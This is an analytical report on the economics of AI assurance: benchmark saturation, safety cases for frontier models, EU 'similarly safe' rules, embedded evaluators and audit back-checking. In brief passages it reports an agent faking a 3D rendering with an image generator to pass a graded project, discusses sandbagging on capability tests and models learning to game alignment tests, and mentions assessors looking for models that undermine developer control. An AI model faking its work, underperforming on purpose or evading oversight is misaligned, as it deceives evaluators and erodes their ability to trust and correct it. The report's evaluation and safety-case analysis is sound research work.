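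If the best agent keeps improving at the same rate, the index will separate it from its rivals for about another year. From October 2025 to November 2026, its odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.026 to 0.70, doubling about every 2.7 months. At that rate, it would reach 90% around September 2027, and the models now at 21% would reach 90% in early 2028, when most of the leading models would be near the top of the scale.

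This extrapolation is rough. Some of the improvement came from better testing conditions, such as a second agent that criticises the first one's work, and the spending limit for Fable 5 was three times that for the other models. The highest achievable score could also be below 100%, since professionals' tastes differ and some projects may have faults that nobody noticed while every agent was failing them.

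Grading will probably also get harder. Judges agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but agreement was easy because nearly every attempt was plainly unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time. The test may therefore become more expensive as its results become more useful.

### Whether worn-out suites stay in use

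If suites survived because they took little work to run, the ones that are easy to run would stay in use after they saturated, and some do. Akhtar and colleagues included benchmarks from developers' reports only if at least five reports had used them, and required recent scores for every benchmark. Nearly half of the resulting sample was still highly saturated by their measure. League tables based on SWE-bench Verified were still appearing four months after OpenAI abandoned it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the suite "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but also reports a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software it uses to run the suite.

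Other users do replace tests that are no longer useful. OpenAI moved to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder suite, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the suite's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, so the suite could produce false passes as well as unfair failures.

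The difference may come from how people use the scores. OpenAI uses test results to make its own decisions about deployment and safety, so a misleading score can harm it. A website that publishes rankings loses much less, and its readers may want the old test because it lets them compare a new model with those of previous years. That is a reason to keep a saturated suite even if it is expensive to run, but it is also a form of lock-in, since a replacement has no past scores to compare against.

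The Remote Labor Index doesn't fit easily with the claim that tests survive only when they save work for both sides. It needs far more human work than an automatically graded test, yet it has lasted through several generations of models, and Anthropic cites it in a product launch. Developers get publicity from a good result, not a saving in hours. But a year of use on leaderboards doesn't show that assessors keep using the test in their decisions, and there is little sign that buyers choose products by its score.

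The claim fits Inspect, which is software for running tests, better than it fits sets of tasks. Inspect can stay useful as models improve because testers can load new tasks into it. The work of writing it can therefore serve many suites over many years, while the work of writing a set of tasks has to prove worthwhile before the tasks become too easy. To learn whether low cost keeps saturated tasks in use, someone would have to compare how often people still run cheap and expensive suites that saturated at about the same time.

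### What private and renewed tests add to the cost

The usual way to prevent models from being trained on a test's answers is to keep the questions secret. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* gives this as the reason for AILuminate's hidden prompts, and the Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. But secrecy means that a trusted organisation has to run the test for everyone, and buyers who doubt a result can't repeat the test themselves.

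Secrecy is also hard to maintain. A developer that hosts its own model receives every question a tester sends it. Singh and colleagues point out that on Chatbot Arena this lets developers collect all the questions put to their models. Unless the tester has an agreement about logging or runs the model on its own computers, the developer may have the questions from a "private" test after the first run. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private tests saturated more slowly, but they had only four, too few to conclude much. Even perfect secrecy wouldn't stop models from genuinely getting better at the task.

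Renewing the questions deals with both problems but means repeating the most laborious part. If a suite takes 2,000 hours to write and people run it 200 times, that is 10 hours of writing per run. Replacing the questions after every 50 runs raises that to 40 hours. The Remote Labor Index bought about 550 past projects from freelancers at an average of $41 each, or roughly $22,500 in total, but more than half weren't included in the final set. Checking and cleaning the projects probably took far more effort than buying them. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, but calls them "resource-intensive".

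Developers can sometimes tune a model to a test even when its questions are new. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask new questions every day, but the questions still have a recognisable style. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Replacing questions also makes scores from different years harder to compare. Organisers can avoid this by keeping some old questions, but those are the ones developers are most likely to have seen.

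AI can reduce some of the work. OpenAI used agents to look for faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and human reviewers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the flagged cases. Automatic grading has been less successful. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human results for older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice, and the center thinks AI judges are still poor at operating that kind of software.

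### Comparing models and showing that one is safe

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An automated test can therefore rank models well and still be badly wrong about whether any of them is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar gap from Epoch AI's tests of models on its own office work. None of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

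Safety decisions usually depend on an absolute standard, but AILuminate's middle grades are relative. A "Good" system does about as well as the reference system. If the reference system gives unacceptable replies to 1% of hazardous prompts, a "Good" system could do so for 0.5% to 1.5% of them. A "Good" chatbot that received 100,000 such prompts a month would then give 500 to 1,500 unacceptable replies. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the replies contain and who reads them, which the comparison doesn't measure.

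A saturated safety test can still be used to check models against an absolute standard. If every model refuses to help with a dangerous request, the test no longer ranks them, but a future model's failure would be a clear warning. Akhtar and colleagues say more generally that saturation is welcome when a valid test shows that models have mastered the task. Running an old safety suite on each new version takes little effort and can catch regressions, provided the model hasn't just learned the test prompts.

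A model that passes all of 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Passing 12,000 prompts lowers that upper limit to about 0.025%, but only for prompts of the same kind. According to MLCommons, the original AILuminate chat benchmark covers one question and one reply at a time and excludes hazards that develop over a longer conversation. A newer draft adds deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells users not to rely solely on the benchmark for safety assessments or due diligence. A grade can be evidence in an argument that a system is safe, but most of that argument still has to be made.

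MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. A buyer learns more from this list than from an empty box on a FactSheet, because it shows that a test existed and the provider objected. But a provider may object to the test's terms or methods even if its model would have done well.

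## Reusable safety cases

A test score alone can't settle whether a developer should release a model. Someone has to explain why the model's failure on a set of hacking problems means it would give criminals little help. A safety case sets out that explanation so that others can check it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Writing one takes a lot of time from engineers and managers in many disciplines, which is partly why Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, looked for ways to reuse them.

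### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model can't help an amateur break into a water company's control system". The evidence might be a test in which the model solved 2 of 40 hacking problems. The argument is the reasoning from the test to the claim, which a test report alone doesn't include.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, for example by listing the ways a model could help an attacker and dealing with each. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with a similar one that can, such as a claim about practice problems. It is easy to forget that decomposition also depends on the list being complete, and substitution on the practice problems resembling real attacks.

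A good safety case also lists its defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For instance, the testers might have picked problems they expected the model to fail.

A long argument can be weak even when each of its claims is likely to be true. If a conclusion depended on ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work should assign probabilities.

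### Patterns, modules and whole cases

Engineers were already reusing safety cases informally by copying text from earlier projects. Kelly and McDermid warn in *Safety Case Patterns* that the new system may not satisfy the old one's assumptions, and that if an argument turns out to be faulty, engineers may not know which other projects copied it.

Kelly and McDermid deliberately proposed sharing argument patterns rather than whole safety cases. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus notes on where to use it and where not to. In one of their examples, the argument is that a system is safe because each of its safety-related functions is safe and the functions either don't affect one another or do so harmlessly. An engineer fills in the functions and finds evidence for each claim. This saves the work of inventing the structure, but the engineer still has to do all the testing.

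A module is a finished part of a safety case that comes with its own evidence. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) developed the idea for aircraft electronics that engineers can reconfigure during the aircraft's life. Certification was traditionally based on one fixed system with one custom-made case, so each reconfiguration could require a new case. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) describes "contracts" that record how the claims in one module support the arguments in another.

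Suppose an AI developer has shown that programs running inside its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, can't reach the internet. Another team could reuse that safety case module, but only if its product doesn't also give the model a web browser outside the sandbox. The contract should state that condition.

Modular arguments require a system designed so that its parts don't interfere with one another (Bate and Kelly, 2003). The software around a language model can meet this condition, but the model mostly can't. Its skills at hacking and at ordinary programming come from the same training and weights, so a developer can't certify one and leave the other open to change.

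The most ambitious kind of reuse applies a whole safety case to a new version of the system. Fenelon and colleagues give the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor at a set temperature, which the operator wants to raise by one degree. Engineers first check that the reactor itself would still be safe. If the new program is then bit-for-bit identical to the old one except for that number, the old test results still apply. But a change from 127 to 128 might make the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, produce code with a different structure. The engineers would then need extra tests, but they could keep the old ones as part of the evidence.

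AI developers can rarely argue that a new version of a model is bit-for-bit identical to the old one, because further training can change a large share of the model's internal numbers. Nobody can reliably tell from those changes which of the model's abilities have changed.

### An argument that a model can't hack

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, published one of the first detailed safety case templates for an advanced AI model in November 2024. It supports an "inability" argument, which is that the model couldn't add much to the risk of cyberattacks even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a shorter sketch of the same kind and warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound.

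The template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released. It then separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Since nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and a plan for taking the model offline.

For familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert looks for software flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer claims that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". At a minimum, the developer has to test the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is thought unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less certain for language models than for people, because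 a language model may fail at a simple task and still manage a difficult one.

The tests are "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. One set covers finding flaws and another exploiting them. The developer also has to justify the pass mark, ideally by giving the same problems to people at each skill level.

Suppose non-experts using only internet search solve 10% of the problems, apprentices solve 40%, and the model solves 15% on its own. The model does much worse than the apprentices, but this result doesn't show how many problems a non-expert could solve with its help. Goemans and colleagues therefore also describe experiments in which people attempt the problems with the model, though these are expensive and difficult to run well.

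Finally, the developer has to show that a low score reflects low ability. The model may have scored low because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. To rule out serious attackers getting much better results, the testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brings little gain, and let an independent reviewer read the records. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models.

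They acknowledge several weak points. Developers have commercial reasons to choose problems the model fails, and strong incentives not to withdraw a product once it is on sale. Governments keep some attack methods secret. A hostile state might also have private data that would let it make the model much better at hacking than the testers could.

### A template for other AI systems

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general set of templates from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They first reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, and found three common gaps. Many cases relied on the claim that a system was "no worse than" something else without establishing that the other thing was safe. Many lacked information on how recent, independent or repeatable the evidence was. At most a tenth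 linked claims to monitoring after release.

The CSIRO templates require the writer to fill these gaps by naming the comparison or threshold, the standard of evidence and the changes that require a new check. The writer also chooses a type of claim, which might be that the system is safe outright, safe relative to another system, safe only within set limits, or safe because it lacks some ability. Lee and colleagues combine these elements into patterns for situations where testing keeps revealing new risks, where there is no correct answer to compare with, where the system keeps changing, and where a decision depends on thresholds.

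Lee and colleagues tried the safety case pattern for tasks with no correct answer on an Australian government pilot. Two people normally score each supplier's bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the safety case, they claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 made-up bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8%. They conclude that the AI process is safe to adopt.

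The evidence is much weaker than the conclusion. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is less than half a bid, and chance alone could produce a gap of about three percentage points in either direction. The case also applies its 5% limit to the new process's own rate instead of the difference between the two processes, so a rate of 4.9% would also have passed. A human and an AI reviewer could both favour the same bad bid, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. The template puts the claim, threshold and data next to one another, which lets a reader spot these problems fairly quickly, but it didn't stop its own designers from claiming too much.

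### Carrying the case to the next model

For systems that keep changing, the CSIRO pattern has the developer show no statistically significant deterioration from the old version to the new one. This is risky with small tests. If the old model solved 2 of 40 hacking problems and the new one solves 6, the success rate has tripled, but a standard significance test wouldn't flag the difference.

The table gives a rough judgement of which parts of an inability case, like the one by Goemans and colleagues, a developer could reuse for a successor model.

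| Part of the old case | Use for the next model |
|---|---|
| Attackers, methods and targets | Usually reusable, after a check for new threats |
| Structure of the argument | Reusable as long as the developer still claims inability |
| Hacking problems | Reusable if the model hasn't seen the answers and the test isn't saturated |
| Pass marks based on human attempts | Reusable if people's other tools haven't changed much |
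| Monitoring and shutdown plans | Reusable for a similar release, but not if anyone can download the new model |
| Test scores | Run the tests again |
| Evidence that testers got the best out of the model | Repeat with current tools and prompts |
| Evidence against sandbagging | Repeat, since a more capable model may be better at it |
| Claim of low ability | Establish again from the new results |

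Reusing parts of a safety case can save work for both the developer and the reviewer, but probably not equally. Suppose the first case took the developer 1,000 hours, 600 of them on parts it can reuse. The next case would take 450 hours if checking the reused parts takes 50 and the rest takes 400 again. A reviewer who spent 100 hours on the first case might have spent 70 of them on test results and the testers' methods, which will be new in the next case and need a fresh review. The developer would then save 55% of its time and the reviewer at most 30%.

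#### How the case lapses

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

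Suppose Anthropic had written an inability case for the model before it. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* explains how to trace the damage when new evidence contradicts a safety case. The engineer starts with the affected evidence and works upwards through every claim that depends on it. Here, the claim that the model scores low on exploiting flaws would fail first. The developer could then no longer claim that the model gives non-experts little help, that familiar attacks pose no unacceptable risk, or that the model is safe to release as far as hacking is concerned. The threat model and the diagram would be as good as before, but they would no longer support the desired conclusion.

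A developer would be wrong to argue that the case still holds just because the model hasn't clearly improved at finding flaws, since attackers can start with publicly known flaws that many organisations haven't fixed.

The jump also weakens the template's argument against sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest that steady improvement across a family of models is some evidence against sudden changes in ability, which helps to rule out sandbagging. A developer whose latest model is well ahead of the trend can't rely on this evidence as much.

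Once the damage is clear, Kelly and McDermid recommend asking whether the requirement can be weakened, the context restricted or more evidence found. Anthropic restricted the context by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A safety case for that release would have to argue that the safeguards work, and the old tests of ability would add very little to it.

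### Models that are "similarly safe"

European rules allow a limited form of this reuse. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models have to assess severe risks such as large cyberattacks, but can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They make the comparison separately for each risk.

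The new model must meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The model's scores on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. And the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty.

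A developer's new flagship model will usually fail the test-score condition, so the provision is mostly useful for smaller or cheaper models. Mythos Preview, for example, would have failed the condition for cyber risk because of its jump in hacking ability. A saturated test hides differences in ability, which makes it easier for a model to qualify.

Most reference models must have gone through the full assessment themselves, and a model that skipped part of it apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one. This should prevent a gradual drift in which each version scores one point higher than the last, until the tenth is ten points above the only model anyone examined properly.

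As an exception, models that were on sale before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as references if the developer knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore rely on a reference model that never had a safety assessment.

The developer gets most of the saving. It no longer has to arrange independent outside tests for that risk or publish a summary of its safety report on the model. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The AI Office, the EU body that receives the report, may have less to read, but it gets no independent results and has to judge whether the comparison is fair. Buyers who might have used the summary have to find the information elsewhere.

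If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. During that time, customers could be using a model whose assessment depends on a comparison that is no longer valid.

Developers can also reuse a free template that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published for the safety frameworks the Code requires. It includes a section on similarly safe models. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatory companies that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could usefully settle how large a "negligible" margin can be.

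### When the conclusion comes first

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and become a paperwork exercise, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must already be safe. Haddon-Cave recommended that organisations keep safety cases short and write them in-house, so that the people who know the system do the thinking.

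A team that reuses the safety case for last year's model starts from its conclusion, and may treat the new tests as a formality. The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases more generally for inviting confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

Reviewers may also disagree, since there is no set of correct answers to check a safety case against. Two experts could accept the same test scores but differ on whether the hacking problems resemble real attacks. Kelly and McDermid complain that updating a safety case already involves more subjective judgement than it should, partly because writers leave assumptions unstated. If approval depends heavily on who reads the case, approval won't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones very well.

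Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for advanced AI more broadly, arguing that AI researchers have borrowed the name and diagrams from older industries but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly start when the model is finished and depend on whether testers can find anything wrong with it. The result could be "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, since a case is supposed to fit a particular system and change with it.

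They also find a specific fault in the cyber template. It links its claim about new kinds of attack directly to the evidence, without an argument connecting the two. The missing argument matters because monitoring and an emergency plan show how a developer would respond to a new kind of attack, but they don't show that the risk of one is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues partly concede this when they list, as a defeater, that the harm could happen faster than anyone could respond.

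The complaint about ignoring a model's development matters less for inability cases than for other safety cases. If a model can't help attackers, its training history makes little difference. But if the developer argues that a capable model is safe because it refuses harmful requests, how the developer trained it to refuse becomes central.

#### Whether templates expose gaps

Supporters of templates can reply that a common structure makes this kind of criticism possible. Feakins and colleagues could point to one claim in one diagram and explain what was missing, which would have been harder with a long report. Lee and colleagues could compare 112 studies because they looked for the same elements in each.

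But the same review shows that writers who follow a structure can still leave gaps. Many of the studies divided their cases into claims, arguments and evidence without defining what counted as safe enough, so a template seems to help a critical reader more than a careless writer.

*Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) reports trials of a set of patterns in two real projects. One criterion was whether the patterns revealed "assurance deficits", or gaps in the grounds for confidence. Two projects are too few to measure how many gaps a pattern exposes or hides. A better test would plant known faults in several safety cases, present half of the cases in a template and half as ordinary reports, and count the faults reviewers found in each format.

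### Safety cases drafted by language models

Language models can already draft the parts of a safety case. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which models produced claims and arguments and sped up early drafting. Without human review, however, the drafts had problems with accuracy and with linking claims to evidence. Lee and colleagues recommend using models to write drafts and people to check them.

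This division of labour could make a safety case faster to write but slower to review. Suppose a team used to write 50 claims, and a reviewer needed two hours to check each, or 100 hours in all. With a language model, the team writes 200 claims in less time than the 50 used to take, but checking them all takes 400 hours. A reviewer who still has only 100 hours can check a quarter of the claims, and so has a 25% chance of examining any particular unsupported one.

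A template adds to the problem because it shows the model exactly what a complete case looks like. The model can then fill in every section, including a list of plausible defeaters, without anyone on the team having thought about them. Such a list, like a polished questionnaire answer, is no longer evidence that the team made an effort.

Software could also help the reviewer by comparing the new case with the last one, marking every changed claim and finding those that still cite old test results. A developer could make this easier by submitting a short list of changes with links to the evidence. Lee and colleagues don't report how many hours reviewers spent on machine-drafted cases, so it's unclear which side gains.

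### Whether AI safety cases have lasted

Safety cases have survived in older industries. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one in a standard graphical notation. But the law or a powerful customer usually requires them. British offshore operators, for example, have had to produce them under regulations dating from 1992. Their long use therefore doesn't show that they save work for both sides.

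Serious interest in safety cases for advanced AI began only in 2024. Two years might be enough for a test, since developers now release several models a year and a safety case could inform each release decision. But most of the published work consists of templates and sketches. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that a complete safety case for an advanced model wasn't yet feasible, and in 2026 Lee and colleagues still described the construction of AI safety cases as at a formative stage. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies, but this doesn't show that a safety case has changed a decision at either company.

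We can't yet use AI safety cases to test the claim that assurance documents and tests survive by saving work. A useful test would follow one developer through perhaps five releases and record how much of each safety case it reused, how long writers and reviewers spent on it, and whether the case ever delayed or changed a release. Reuse of argument patterns will be harder to track than reuse of whole cases, because a team can copy the structure of an argument without citing the source.

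## Costly assurance that persists, and checks that keep cheap assurance informative

Some AI developers have begun letting outsiders examine their models and working methods in far more depth than a questionnaire or a benchmark allows, which takes a lot of work on both sides. These deep assessments are the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that assurance documents and tests last only when they save work for both sides, because if the claim were true, the assessments should disappear.

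### The price of a deep assessment

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit for companies that build the most capable models. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, for an estimated $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company's risks as a whole, for about $1 million or more. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, for several million dollars a year. This last estimate is the least certain, because nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

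A deep audit could still be cheap for each decision it informs. If 1,000 business customers relied on a $1 million audit, it would cost $1,000 per customer, probably less than a serious test of their own. But to save money, they would have to drop some of their own checks, and there is no evidence yet that any customer has.

The newest kind of deep assessment places outside researchers inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions.

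Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check that evidence themselves.

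OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control. At $20,000 per person per month, an invented but plausible figure, the labour alone for those 24 person-months of skilled work would cost $480,000.

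Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which Transluce will spend six weeks from early December 2026 reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publicly report any refusals. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

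Critics wanted more access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These restrictions protect the developer, but each adds negotiation and leaves less in the report for others to reuse.

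Precautions against leaks may add more work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two under discussion: having a developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The first would take up the developer's staff time. The second would stop a specialist from splitting the week between two developers, which is one of the few ways to spread the expense of scarce expertise.

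Illinois will require some of this work by law from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law, signed in July, as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

### Whether deep assessment refutes the claim

The case against the claim is that developers have accepted these assessments before any law required them to, even though the assessments don't appear to save either side any hours. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions when it can't publish all the evidence behind them, and evaluators want to influence how developers handle risk. Those are good reasons to do the work, but they aren't savings in the narrow sense.

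A defender of the claim could reply that no assessment requiring less work answers the same question. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If so, a test just before release isn't a workable alternative, and the laborious assessment may require the least work of any that would succeed. This defence is reasonable only if someone writes down the question and the acceptable ways of answering it before seeing which assessment lasts, because otherwise it could explain away almost any counterexample.

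The claim might instead hold only where the law doesn't interfere and the stakes are modest. This fits the older record fairly well, since hospital accreditation and offshore safety cases both had legal support. "High stakes" also needs to be defined in advance, perhaps by comparing the price of an assessment with the harm it could prevent. A $1 million audit is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by more than 0.1 percentage points, but almost never if the worst outcome is a $1 million loss. If so, deep assessments should persist for the few companies building the most capable models and remain rare among ordinary vendors. That can be tested, but the narrower claim would not cover the systems that worry people most.

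It is also too early to say that deep assessments have survived. METR has the closest thing to a record, having reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before October 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, but a first round doesn't show that companies will keep renewing it.

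Illinois won't have three years of mandatory audits until 2030, and those will show only that developers obey the law. The voluntary assessments of 2027 should be more informative. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment early that year, although they haven't settled the details. If developers keep renewing such arrangements after public attention has moved on, even though they could have satisfied the same audience with less, that would count strongly against the strict claim. The result would still be hard to interpret, because several companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and that pledge puts some pressure on them even though it isn't a law.

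The evidence isn't yet good enough to call the claim false. An exception for law and high stakes seems the most likely outcome, because that matches what happened in older industries.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Few assessors would have the resources to examine every vendor closely. They may not need to if there is a credible chance that someone will recheck a document or test that took little work to produce. The best evidence for this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. The factory ordinarily chooses and pays the auditor.

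*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed under the usual system. The others were each randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians also repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

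Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks found that 59% did. At least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit must therefore have got a favourable report, even if every plant within it did too. Plants within the limit were thus at most about 1.13 times as likely to get a favourable report as plants over it, so the regulator could learn very little from the audits about which plants were clean.

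Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more accurate under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their competence. If false reports about particulates fell by the same 80%, the likelihood ratio could have risen as high as 5.7.

The change improved the audit reports, and the plants also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters. But the experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the results, so it doesn't show that back-checks would have worked if factories had still chosen and paid their auditors.

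#### How far AI assessment differs

Developers still choose their evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better but doesn't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This arrangement looks much more like a long business relationship than random assignment of evaluators for a fixed fee.

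OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce is a little closer to Gujarat's, because Transluce accepts no payment. But OpenAI provides the computing and workspace and must approve the people Transluce sends. It is sensible that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but Gujarat's factories had no say in which auditor came.

A bigger difference is that two technicians who measure the same chimney can expect similar answers. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to game it. Two evaluators can therefore disagree about such a risk without either being careless or dishonest.

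Back-checks are therefore most useful for narrower statements. A second assessor can rerun a test of a hiring tool's error rate, or check whether a vendor closed former employees' accounts. Accountants who peer-review SOC 2 audits already reopen a few finished files, but they read the files rather than repeat the tests.

### How many vendors to check

Let *G* be what a vendor gains by faking an artifact, *q* the chance that someone checks it in depth, and *D* what the vendor loses if the check exposes the fake. If the vendor cares only about its average financial result, faking pays unless

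*q* × *D* > *G*.

Suppose faking saves a vendor $40,000 and detection costs it $1 million in lost contracts. Then the chance of detection, *q*, must exceed 4% to make faking unprofitable. If a deep check costs $50,000 and the organiser checks a random 5% of vendors, the average cost is $2,500 per vendor, compared with $50,000 for checking everyone. If 40 buyers use each vendor's artifact, the checks cost $62.50 per purchase. A shared document could easily save enough hours to cover that cost.

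This result assumes that a check always finds the fault. If a check finds it with probability *d*, the condition becomes *q* × *d* × *D* > *G*. The table shows what happens when this and the other assumptions in the example change.

| Change to the example | Share of vendors to check (more than) | Average cost per vendor at that share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4% | $2,000 |
| A check finds only half of the fakes | 8% | $4,000 |
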